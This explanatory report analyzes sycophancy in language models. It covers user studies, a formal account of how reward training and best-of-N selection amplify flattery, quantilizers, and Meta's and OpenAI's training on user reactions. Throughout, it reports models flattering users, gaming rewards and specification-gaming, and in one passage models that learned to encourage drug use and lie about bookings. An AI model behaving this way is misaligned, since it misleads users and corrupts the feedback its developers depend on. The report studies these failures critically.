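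Comparing the affirming chatbot with a neutral one also makes the harm look less certain. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. But much of the gap in their experiments may have come from criticism making people more apologetic, and a smaller part from flattery making them less so.

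Naveed and Fain, who work independently of these teams, instead used an ordinary model as the comparison. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. Another was told to put accuracy first, disagree where appropriate and remain respectful. The other two had mildly or strongly sycophantic instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer to a factual question.

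| Version | Correct after pressure | Difference in satisfaction from accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version significantly less satisfying than any of the others, and they also found it less respectful. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, so there was no sign that more flattery than usual wins more approval. With about 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed a small difference.

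This suggests that the lift rule's second premise may fail for extra flattery, yet conditioning could still make a model less candid. If some of an ordinary model's answers resemble the accuracy-first version, conditioning on satisfaction would remove those disproportionately. Strongly sycophantic answers would become more likely only because the accuracy-first ones lower the average satisfaction. This is an inference, since Naveed and Fain did no conditioning and measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. They also point out that their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement.

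Their second study, with 198 people, shows that people can be less satisfied with a chatbot without getting worse or better help from it. Participants wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them using a chatbot's feedback. People with the accuracy-first version added more text than those with the mildly sycophantic one. The emails improved in every group, as graded by a language model, and their final quality did not differ significantly between groups. The emails may have been too easy to write for honest criticism to matter much.

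### When reward training increases agreement

Preferences like these affect a model through the reward that developers build from them. Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when training on such a reward makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that don't. For the ideal result of reward training with a KL penalty, they prove that

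change in share of agreeing answers = p × (1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) ÷ W

Here p is the share of the reference model's answers that agree. W₁ is the average of e^(reward ÷ β) over agreeing answers, W₀ is the average over the others, and W is the average over all answers. A higher β penalises moving away from the reference model more strongly. Agreement becomes more common exactly when W₁ is greater than W₀.

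If the reward divided by β is the logarithm of the acceptance rate, then W₁, W₀ and W are acceptance rates, and the formula is the lift rule written as a difference. For the first café owner, W₁ is 0.9 and W₀, the average rate for the candid and vague answers, is about 0.467. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.467) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.076, which is the rise from 10 to 17.6 per cent.

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects a mistake. If a model agrees with a particular false belief in one answer out of a thousand, doubling that rate would still make it agree in only two. Well-known facts therefore have some protection that open questions about a business plan lack.

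A reward model learns its scores from people's choices, so Shapira and colleagues also ask which choices cause the problem. They examine choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that people choose the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the average is positive, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher mean score, and light training increases agreement. This result is exact if the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices; otherwise, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

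People can choose the agreeing answer more than half the time and still produce a reward that favours correction on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful, and people prefer them to a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that people prefer it only 1 per cent of the time. People then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons. But the log-odds of choosing agreement are +0.41 for the tactful answers and −4.6 for the fawning ones, so the average is about −0.09.

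Very light training on these scores would make agreement slightly less common, but harder training would make it more common. At β = 1, agreement would rise from 50 to 57 per cent of answers, because the tactful answers would increase by more than the fawning ones, which almost disappear, would decrease. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the early results, might wrongly conclude that the reward discourages agreement. These figures are invented, but Shapira and colleagues prove that both kinds of reversal can happen.

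Shapira and colleagues also suggest two reasons why people might reward agreement with a mistake. A rater may favour the supportive answer out of kindness without sharing the belief, or may hold the same false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. They therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They did not test this, but it would be important if true, because reactions from ordinary users nearly always come from the person who asked, as did the thumbs-up ratings behind the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

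### Sixty-four answers on each side

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's position and 64 putting accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

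The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The second premise therefore held on those prompts, but on most prompts the reward models scored the correction higher. The prompts were questions with known answers, where one would expect people's preference for truth to have the most effect.

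The researchers then checked whether the scores predict behaviour. They split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a second language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This supports the theory well, because the same method of optimisation had opposite effects depending on the reward. The second model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison doesn't isolate the reward from the rest of the training.

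Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of answers in their scoring test may also differ in style, because they came from different instructions. A reward model might prefer the more encouraging style regardless of agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or positive wording. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer tone did not significantly raise people's quality ratings, which is somewhat reassuring. But reward models may be more sensitive to tone than people are, so the 30 to 40 per cent figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

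Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing is

penalty = β × log(W₁ ÷ W₀)

if W₁ is greater than W₀, and zero otherwise. For the first café owner, with β = 1, the penalty is about 0.66. It makes training treat flattering answers as if the owner accepted them 46.7 per cent of the time, the same as the rest. Flattery stays at 10 per cent, while candid answers rise to 64 per cent and vague ones fall to 26. The other preferences in the reward still count, and Shapira and colleagues prove that no other way of preventing the increase stays closer to the result of ordinary training.

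The paper does not test the penalty in training, but it cites Papadatos and Freedman, who found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. A developer would need a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply their beliefs rather than state them. A model under training might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer would also need to know which beliefs are false, but when a café owner asks whether a plan is sound, nobody has settled that yet. And the penalty only stops agreement from growing, so a model that already flattered too much would continue to do so.

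### Users who want the truth

Naveed and Fain mention an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people who were asked what they expected from AI named truthfulness more often than any other value. They were probably sincere, but people can punish a model for flattering them only when they notice the flattery.

People notice sycophancy fairly easily in other people's conversations. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people across three samples read an exchange between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. In the samples where the researchers had made some chatbots agreeable and others challenging, readers gave the agreeable ones clearly higher scores for sycophancy. The ratings had three distinct components: obsequiousness (excessive flattery and apparent eagerness to please), excitement and uncritical agreement. Readers thought less of chatbots that showed obsequiousness,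 the most conspicuous of the three, and more of those that seemed excited. Uncritical agreement had mixed associations with their opinions of the chatbot, so leaving out a necessary objection did not reliably put them off.

People seem to find it harder to notice flattery directed at themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Nobody had told them to expect a difference, and 12 noticed none. One participant said that someone absorbed in their own line of thinking wouldn't see it. The sample is very small, but larger experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and according to the preprint they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical one.

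Some users notice flattery in everyday use, but not all of them reject it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some people complained that praise had become meaningless because the system would validate any position, and some lost confidence in their work once they realised that their confidence had rested on flattery. About 1.3 per cent of the discussions described a problem with trust. Others valued the validation and credited it with helping their mental health.

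In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of warning users by having 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

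Both warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. If a developer used these reactions as the target, the warnings would slightly reduce the advantage of flattery. The warnings did not significantly change people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the relationship, although the data don't rule out a small improvement. People who saw a warning felt as well understood by the chatbot as those who didn't. Everyone in the experiment used a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether warned users would have preferred a candid one.

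In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people had up to 12 conversations about personal matters with either an affirming chatbot or a neutral one. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm. People with the affirming chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and felt increasingly understood. By the end they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the chatbot wouldn't measure that difference. Users might still tire of flattery over a longer period, since three weeks may be too short for them to see the results of bad advice.

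The objection is right about obvious flattery, which a model conditioned on acceptance would learn to avoid. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly saw a model learn to leave out filler praise because a simulated user disliked it. But the same pressure can favour flattery that people don't notice. Suppose half of the flattering answers about the café are gushing, and the owner accepts 20 per cent of them. The other half quietly go along with the plan, and the owner accepts 90 per cent of those. The acceptance rates for candid and vague answers remain at 50 and 40 per cent. Conditioning then cuts gushing answers from 5 per cent of the total to 2, and raises quiet agreement from 5 per cent to over 9. The model would seem less sycophantic to the owner, although flattering answers overall had risen from 10 per cent to nearly 12.

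## How hard the target is pressed

Conditioning on acceptance and maximising it differ mainly in degree. For the café owner who had no way to check the forecast, conditioning once raised the share of flattering answers from 10 to 17.6 per cent. Maximising would raise it to 100 per cent, because this owner accepts flattering answers most often. Conditioning once looks much safer on these figures, but a developer can get most of the way to maximising by repeating the conditioning.

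### From conditioning to maximising

Conditioning is itself a mild form of maximising. Luo and colleagues show that conditioning on a comment gives the best possible result of a certain kind of reward training, in which the reward is the logarithm of the comment's probability and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. For the café owner, let p(y) be the reference model's probability of writing answer y, a(y) the owner's chance of accepting it, and q(y) the new model's probability of writing it. With a penalty of weight β, training seeks the highest value of

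average of log a(y) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where the average is over the answers that the new model writes. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of which q is best. Since the KL divergence is itself an average, of log(q(y) ÷ p(y)), both terms fit under one average, and the objective becomes

−β × average of log [ q(y) ÷ (p(y) × a(y)^(1/β)) ]

Let Z be the sum of p(y) × a(y)^(1/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution, q*(y) = p(y) × a(y)^(1/β) ÷ Z, and the objective is now

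β × log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best new model is q*. When β = 1, the formula for q* is Bayes' rule and Z is the overall acceptance rate. For other values of β, each acceptance rate is raised to the power 1/β.

A smaller β widens the gaps between acceptance rates. The first café owner accepts 90 per cent of flattering answers and 50 per cent of candid ones, which gives flattery an advantage of 1.8 to 1. At β = 0.2 this advantage is raised to the power of 5, which makes it about 19 to 1, and flattery makes up 73 per cent of answers. At β = 2 the power is a half, and flattery makes up only 13 per cent.

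Because of the penalty, a model trained at β = 1 doesn't flatter every time. Constant flattery would get a reward of log 0.9, or −0.11, but a KL penalty of 2.30 would bring its total to −2.41. The unchanged reference model scores −0.70, and the conditioned model gets the best possible score, −0.67. At β = 0.2 the penalty for the same divergence is a fifth as large, so constant flattery scores −0.57, which is better than the reference model, and the best mixture scores −0.50.

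Setting β = 1 matches conditioning only when the reward is a logarithm. If each accepted answer earned 1 point and each rejected answer 0, β = 1 would raise flattery to 14.6 per cent and β = 0.1 would raise it to 88 per cent. So the value of β alone doesn't show how hard a developer has pressed the target. Researchers usually compare methods by their KL distance from the reference model.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that several recent training projects omit the KL penalty. Without it, the optimum is constant flattery, and how close the model gets depends on the details of the training and when it stops. Models can learn to exploit a flaw in the reward quickly. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers planted a fake reward for the word "absolutely" and trained for 100 steps. Models that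 reason before answering exploited it sooner than models that don't, but both ended up close to the maximum.

### Repeated rounds

A developer who conditions a model on acceptance can retrain it on the resulting answers, which makes the conditioned model the new starting point, and then condition again. Each round multiplies every answer's probability by its acceptance rate once more. After t rounds the acceptance rate carries the power t, exactly as in reward training with β = 1/t. For the first café owner, if acceptance rates stay fixed and each retraining copies the target perfectly, the result is:

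| Rounds | Equivalent β | Candid | Flattering | Vague | Owner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60% | 10% | 30% | 51% |
| 1 | 1 | 58.8% | 17.6% | 23.5% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 53.8% | 29.0% | 17.2% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 44.9% | 43.6% | 11.5% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 23.2% | 73.0% | 3.8% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 89% |

Acceptance rises every round, so a developer who watched only the last column would think the model was steadily improving. It would be improving for the owner with the previous tenant's accounts, since five rounds with that owner make 99 per cent of answers candid and almost eliminate flattery.

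Something like this can happen without anyone planning it. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for a prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and the picks end up in datasets that developers use for training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that when users choose from a very large number of options, t rounds of picking and retraining are equivalent to reward training with β = 1/t, although nobody computes a reward. With fewer options the change is slower, because one round can multiply an output's probability by at most the number of options. If the model is retrained on picked outputs alone for long enough, it ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward.

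Fresh data from outside the loop limits the drift. If half of each round's training data came from the original café model, flattery would reach 21 per cent after five rounds and level off at about 24 per cent, still more than double its original share. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that, with such data mixed in, the reward still rises above its starting level but the model stays within a fixed KL distance of where it began.

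The audience may change too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study users whose tastes drift toward whatever the model shows them. If the model trains only on what users pick, one kind of output can become locked in, crowding out everything else, once it dominates what users see and their tastes have moved close to it. With enough outside data in every round, the model and its users settle into the same state wherever they started. In the café example, an owner used to praise might find a candid answer harsher than before, which would increase flattery's advantage. But the drift is an assumption of the theory, and some ChatGPT users instead decided that constant praise was worthless, which would make them less likely to accept flattery.

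### Imitating people who score well

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) argues for conditioning as a way to build agents. If a program adjusts an image to get the highest possible "cat" score from a classifier, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator given the caption "cat" draws a normal cat, because it stays close to the pictures it was trained on. Marks hopes to get the same benefit from agents that learn from records of human behaviour and then imitate the people who scored well. If nobody in the records knocked over a vase, such an agent probably won't either, even if the score doesn't account for vases.

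This argument works well for vases and for strange new ways of deceiving people, but it is much weaker for flattery. Ordinary people and models flatter all the time, so an agent can flatter without departing from its records.

An agent that imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore considers adding the agent's own attempts to the records and retraining it, as in the online decision transformer, a version of the Decision Transformer that keeps learning as it acts. The developer then has to decide what score to ask for:

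- A fixed score, such as 100, which stays the same as the agent improves. The agent aims for a result that is good enough.
- A percentile, such as the top 5 per cent of scores so far, which rises as the agent improves. Marks prefers this option.
- No single score, but a preference for higher ones in proportion to e^reward. Marks is wary of this option, because an action with a very high reward becomes likely even if people hardly ever took it. It is the same as reward training with a KL penalty.

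Conditioning on a good but unexceptional score can reduce flattery, an advantage that the formulas above don't capture. Suppose that "accepted" means four or five stars. The first café owner gives five stars to 10 per cent of candid answers, 60 per cent of flattering ones and 10 per cent of vague ones, and four stars to 40, 30 and 30 per cent respectively. Conditioning on five stars raises the share of flattering answers to 40 per cent. Conditioning on exactly four lowers it to 8 per cent, because flattering answers usually get five. Ordinary reward training would still favour five stars over four. Conditioning on four stars would also exploit this owner's taste for praise if more than about 37 per cent of flattering answers got four stars. Requesting a higher score tends to exploit raters more.

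Conditioning also keeps the variety that maximising removes, which helps a user who wants several drafts to choose from. But the model has to learn how answers at every rating are written, which is harder than learning to score well, so its answers may be worse.

In the comments on the post, a critic objected that one lucky discovery could suddenly change an agent's behaviour. If an agent that usually scores around 100 finds a bug worth 10,000, the score it treats as high may jump, and it may use the bug from then on. Marks replied that the developer calculates the target from the records, and that the agent only tries to imitate the past attempts that reached it. If the target is the top 5 per cent of 10,000 recorded attempts, 500 attempts qualify and only one of them used the bug, so an agent that always used it would imitate the other 499 poorly.

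Marks's count supports a slow start, but the growth after that is fast. The agent uses the bug in 0.2 per cent of its next attempts. If those attempts replace the old records, the bug accounts for 4 per cent of the new top 5 per cent. That share multiplies by 20 in the next round, to 80 per cent, and then reaches 100. Marks suggests drawing a fixed share of the records, perhaps half, from the original human data. This hardly helps if the developer takes the top 5 per cent of both halves together, because attempts that use the bug soon fill it. The share would rise from 0.2 per cent to 2, 20 and then 100, which takes the same number of rounds.

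Marks hopes people would notice bad behaviour while it was still rare and rate it lower. They might notice a bug in a game, but they would be less likely to notice an answer that quietly goes along with a bad business plan, since many people don't recognise flattery aimed at them.

Repeatedly retraining on the top-scoring fraction is an established optimisation technique called the cross-entropy method. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when scores are noisy, the method favours options whose good results are especially good, rather than the option with the best average. Lucky results can therefore bias it much as they bias a Decision Transformer.

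### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor turned the idea of a percentile target into a method with a guarantee, called a quantilizer. It ranks ordinary answers by predicted score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, wrote in its announcement *New paper* (2015) that the method is meant for cases where the score leaves out something people care about.

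Answers in the top fraction become 1/q times as common, and all others disappear. So no kind of answer can become more than 1/q times as common, however high its score. With q = 0.1, the limit is ten times. A quantilizer's answers therefore do at most ten times as much harm on average as ordinary answers, and proving this doesn't require knowing what the harm is.

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is a lie that the café owner always accepts. A maximiser would tell this lie every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would tell it at most once in 1,000 answers.

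In the café example, the limit gives no protection against flattery when q = 0.1. Flattering answers are 10 per cent of the total and the first owner accepts them most often, so they are exactly the top tenth. The quantilizer picks only from them and flatters every time. This is within the limit, because ten times 10 per cent is 100 per cent. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer also picks from the better-received candid answers, and 20 per cent of its answers are flattering. A developer would need to know how common flattery was before choosing q.

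MIRI also lists as weaknesses that results depend heavily on the source of the ordinary answers and that quantilizers do poorly when they have to act repeatedly. The second problem matters in conversation because if a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chose each message separately, a particular run of three messages could become 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times as common. Choosing a whole conversation at once would keep the limit at 10, but the system would have to predict the user's side of it.

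*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes when the guarantee is useful. Carey treats the designer's real aim as a stated score plus an unstated part that human demonstrations satisfy on average. If the stated score can be too high by any amount but too low by only a limited amount, a quantilizer offers the best guaranteed result. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

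Carey also tried quantilizers on three games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, though the real aim was to travel. Reinforcement learning taught it to lean over and fall. In a pinball game, another system learned to trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning at the real aim in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation in the other two. Staying close to human behaviour seems to have mattered more than selecting the highest-scoring human behaviour.

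### The methods at equal strength

The café example allows a direct comparison of the methods, again with the owner who can't check and assuming that every method works perfectly. The last column is the KL distance from the reference model.

| Method | Flattering | Candid | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| Conditioning once | 17.6% | 58.8% | 0.03 |
| Training once on accepted answers only | 17.6% | 58.8% | 0.03 |
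| Best-of-10 selection | 65.1% | 34.9% | 1.03 |
| Five rounds of conditioning and retraining | 73.0% | 23.2% | 1.15 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.2 | 73.0% | 23.2% | 1.15 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |
| Reinforcement learning without a penalty, run to the end | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

Imitating accepted answers has the same effect as conditioning because accepted answers already follow the conditioned distribution. The method's name is a poor guide to the result. Here, conditioning five times does more damage than best-of-10 selection, and a quantilizer, which Taylor designed for safety, does as much damage as unlimited maximising.

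Best-of-N selection does differ in kind from conditioning in one respect. Shapira and colleagues show that it weights each answer by a power of its rank. If an answer outscores a fraction U of ordinary answers, and there are no ties, selection multiplies its probability by

N × U^(N−1)

With N = 10, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes ten times as common, and one in the middle becomes about a fiftieth as common. The margin by which an answer outscores the others makes no difference. Suppose the owner accepted 51 per cent of flattering answers, instead of 90, and 50 per cent of candid ones. Conditioning once would raise flattery from 10 to 10.2 per cent, and five rounds would raise it to 10.9. Best-of-10 selection would still raise it to 65 per cent if the reward model scored answers only by whether they were flattering or candid. Real scores vary within each kind, which would weaken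 the effect, but selection can turn a trivial preference into a large change.

Experiments broadly support comparing methods by KL distance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a trusted reward model in place of people, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised against the imitations. Reinforcement learning had to move further from the reference model than best-of-N selection did, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. But the relationship between the imitation's score and the trusted model's score was similar for the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the imitation's score at a given distance, with no measurable gain in the trusted score. So the penalty can keep a model from moving too far, but it doesn't seem to make the answers better at a given distance.

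Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters judged pairs of answers, and much smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. The researchers then applied two methods to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. One was best-of-N selection, and the other was the ideal result of reward training with a KL penalty, which they calculated by reweighting the answers. The best achievable improvement followed the same law for both:

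improvement ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance. Once K exceeds roughly log M, pressing harder brings no further gain and may do harm. Doubling the useful distance means squaring the amount of data, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a million.

Other studies find the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as N grew, but it kept rising with a more cautious version of the selection rule. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold and proposes tuning N or the softness of the selection to stop there. Soft selection picks at random but favours higher scores, so an overrated answer isn't always chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*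 (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. The better soft settings added 8 or 9 percentage points, and very soft selection lost most of that gain.

To find such a threshold, a developer needs a measure of quality besides the score, such as a correct answer or a trusted judge. Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter model, whose choices counted as correct by definition. More comparisons made the small models agree with it more closely, which is why more data made harder optimisation safe. If the comparisons come from café owners who like praise, more comparisons will make the reward model better at predicting that they like praise. Every acceptance rate in the café example is exact, so prediction errors don't cause the flattering answers, and a million more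 comparisons would still leave flattery at 73 per cent after five rounds.

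## Training for approval

Meta and OpenAI have trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. Meta's became more cheerful and started saying goodbye too early. OpenAI's flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. When researchers rewarded models for the approval of simulated users, the models learned to encourage drug use and lie about bookings.

### Predicting hearts

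Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, or "love" reaction, to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. They chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely linked to people still using the chatbot in their second week. This is only a correlation, and they don't report whether training for hearts kept more people using the chatbot.

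The researchers collected a million logged replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a small model to predict which replies had received one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the predictor scored the first higher about 85 per cent of the time. It was even better at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

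But the predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. The replies with hearts were typically encouraging messages, warm endings to a conversation, or factual answers that users thought were correct. The predictor also sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because users rarely give them hearts. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct this.

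The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each version had a helpfulness reward, based on annotators' choices, with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. The versions differed in the weight given to the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training used repeated best-of-4 selection with a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

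| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | False refusals | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the moderate version and 28 per cent with the aggressive one, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 1 to 19 per cent and 19 to 37 per cent. The intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one person may have written many of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The predictor's scores had risen by 18 and 33 per cent, not far from the live results, so the model was gaining real hearts and not merely exploiting errors in the predictor.

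Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages mean little for a Bradley–Terry score, because only the differences between scores predict people's choices. If the published scores are on that scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56 per cent of the time. Some of this loss might have occurred with any third reward, because the helpfulness weight stayed at 0.7 while its share of the total fell from 70 per cent to 54. The researchers in fact found that hearts generally rose with helpfulness, but fell as safety rose.

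Unsafe replies became slightly more common with both the moderate and the aggressive weight on hearts. The moderate version also refused fewer harmless requests, as expected when refusals earn a lower reward, but the aggressive version refused almost as many as the baseline. The paper gives no margins of error for these safety figures, so the differences may be partly noise.

### Saying goodbye

The most visible change was in tone, with replies becoming more positive and using more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by no more than 2 per cent. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

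The aggressive version also said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When a user typed gibberish several times, it replied "Bye!" or "Take care" each time. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of the paper's comparisons, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline asks what is on their mind, while the reply with the higher heart score adds that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources.

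The training data help to explain this, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. By the lift rule, conditioning once on a heart would double their share from 0.72 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, and both trained versions produced an even larger share. But people often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, so the heart may have had little to do with the word "bye". If so, saying it sooner would get few extra hearts, and most of the live gain probably came from the warmer tone.

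Repeated goodbyes are a shallow form of gaming. They exploit a surface feature of popular replies, but anyone can see them, and they don't give the user a false belief. Dropping the follow-up question is more harmful because an unhappy user may need to be asked one, though it still doesn't bypass the user's judgement.

The model would be manipulating users if it left warnings out of relationship advice because they reduced its hearts, or told a lonely user that nobody else understood them. The study doesn't report either behavior, but its measures could easily have missed both. The researchers tracked hearts, average helpfulness and safety scores, sentiment and a few verbal habits, none of which shows whether a reassuring reply was true. The predictor could barely distinguish fact from falsehood, so the reward for hearts would do little to discourage a comforting mistake, leaving only the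 helpfulness and safety rewards to do so.

Han and colleagues limited the gaming by trying several weights and checking the results. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score. This should allow "bye" when a user is leaving and discourage it otherwise.

### Other signals from users

A model trained for hearts learned to say goodbye, but training for a different reaction can give a model the opposite incentive. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tried predicting hearts, but the only signals that worked reliably were a thumbs-up and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. Training for the second signal rewards a model for keeping people talking.

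Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, even after extensive filtering. They used the two signals only to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. In week-long live tests, seven of eight new models increased engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent on a measure of its breadth and 19.4 per cent on a measure of its depth. These figures show that the models achieved Meta's aim, but not whether people were better off for chatting more.

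Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, tested what happens when the reward is a single reaction. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) continued 1,500 real conversations with a simulated user. When they chose replies only to make the user agree with the chatbot, predicted return visits rose by 95 per cent as much as with a reward combining 26 signals. But users wrote shorter messages. They also showed fewer signs of distress, and the researchers concluded that they were revealing less rather than feeling better.

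With the combined reward, distress stayed about the same and expressions of appreciation increased. In a live test, more real users also returned to a version trained on this reward. This is encouraging, but the company was studying its own product, and return visits are a commercial goal as well as necessary for helping users. The training method also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues used the combined reward for reinforcement learning, replies grew from 116 words to 253 without adding much content, and simulated users showed less insight. Using the same reward only to select among replies hadn't caused these problems.

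### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and the model's replies tended to be "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In the second account, from 2 May, OpenAI is less definite about the cause. It had released the new reward for thumbs-up ratings together with changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards, so adding a reward can weaken the main one even if the main one's weight stays the same. When researchers at Meta added a reward for hearts, the helpfulness reward kept its weight but became a smaller share of the mix.

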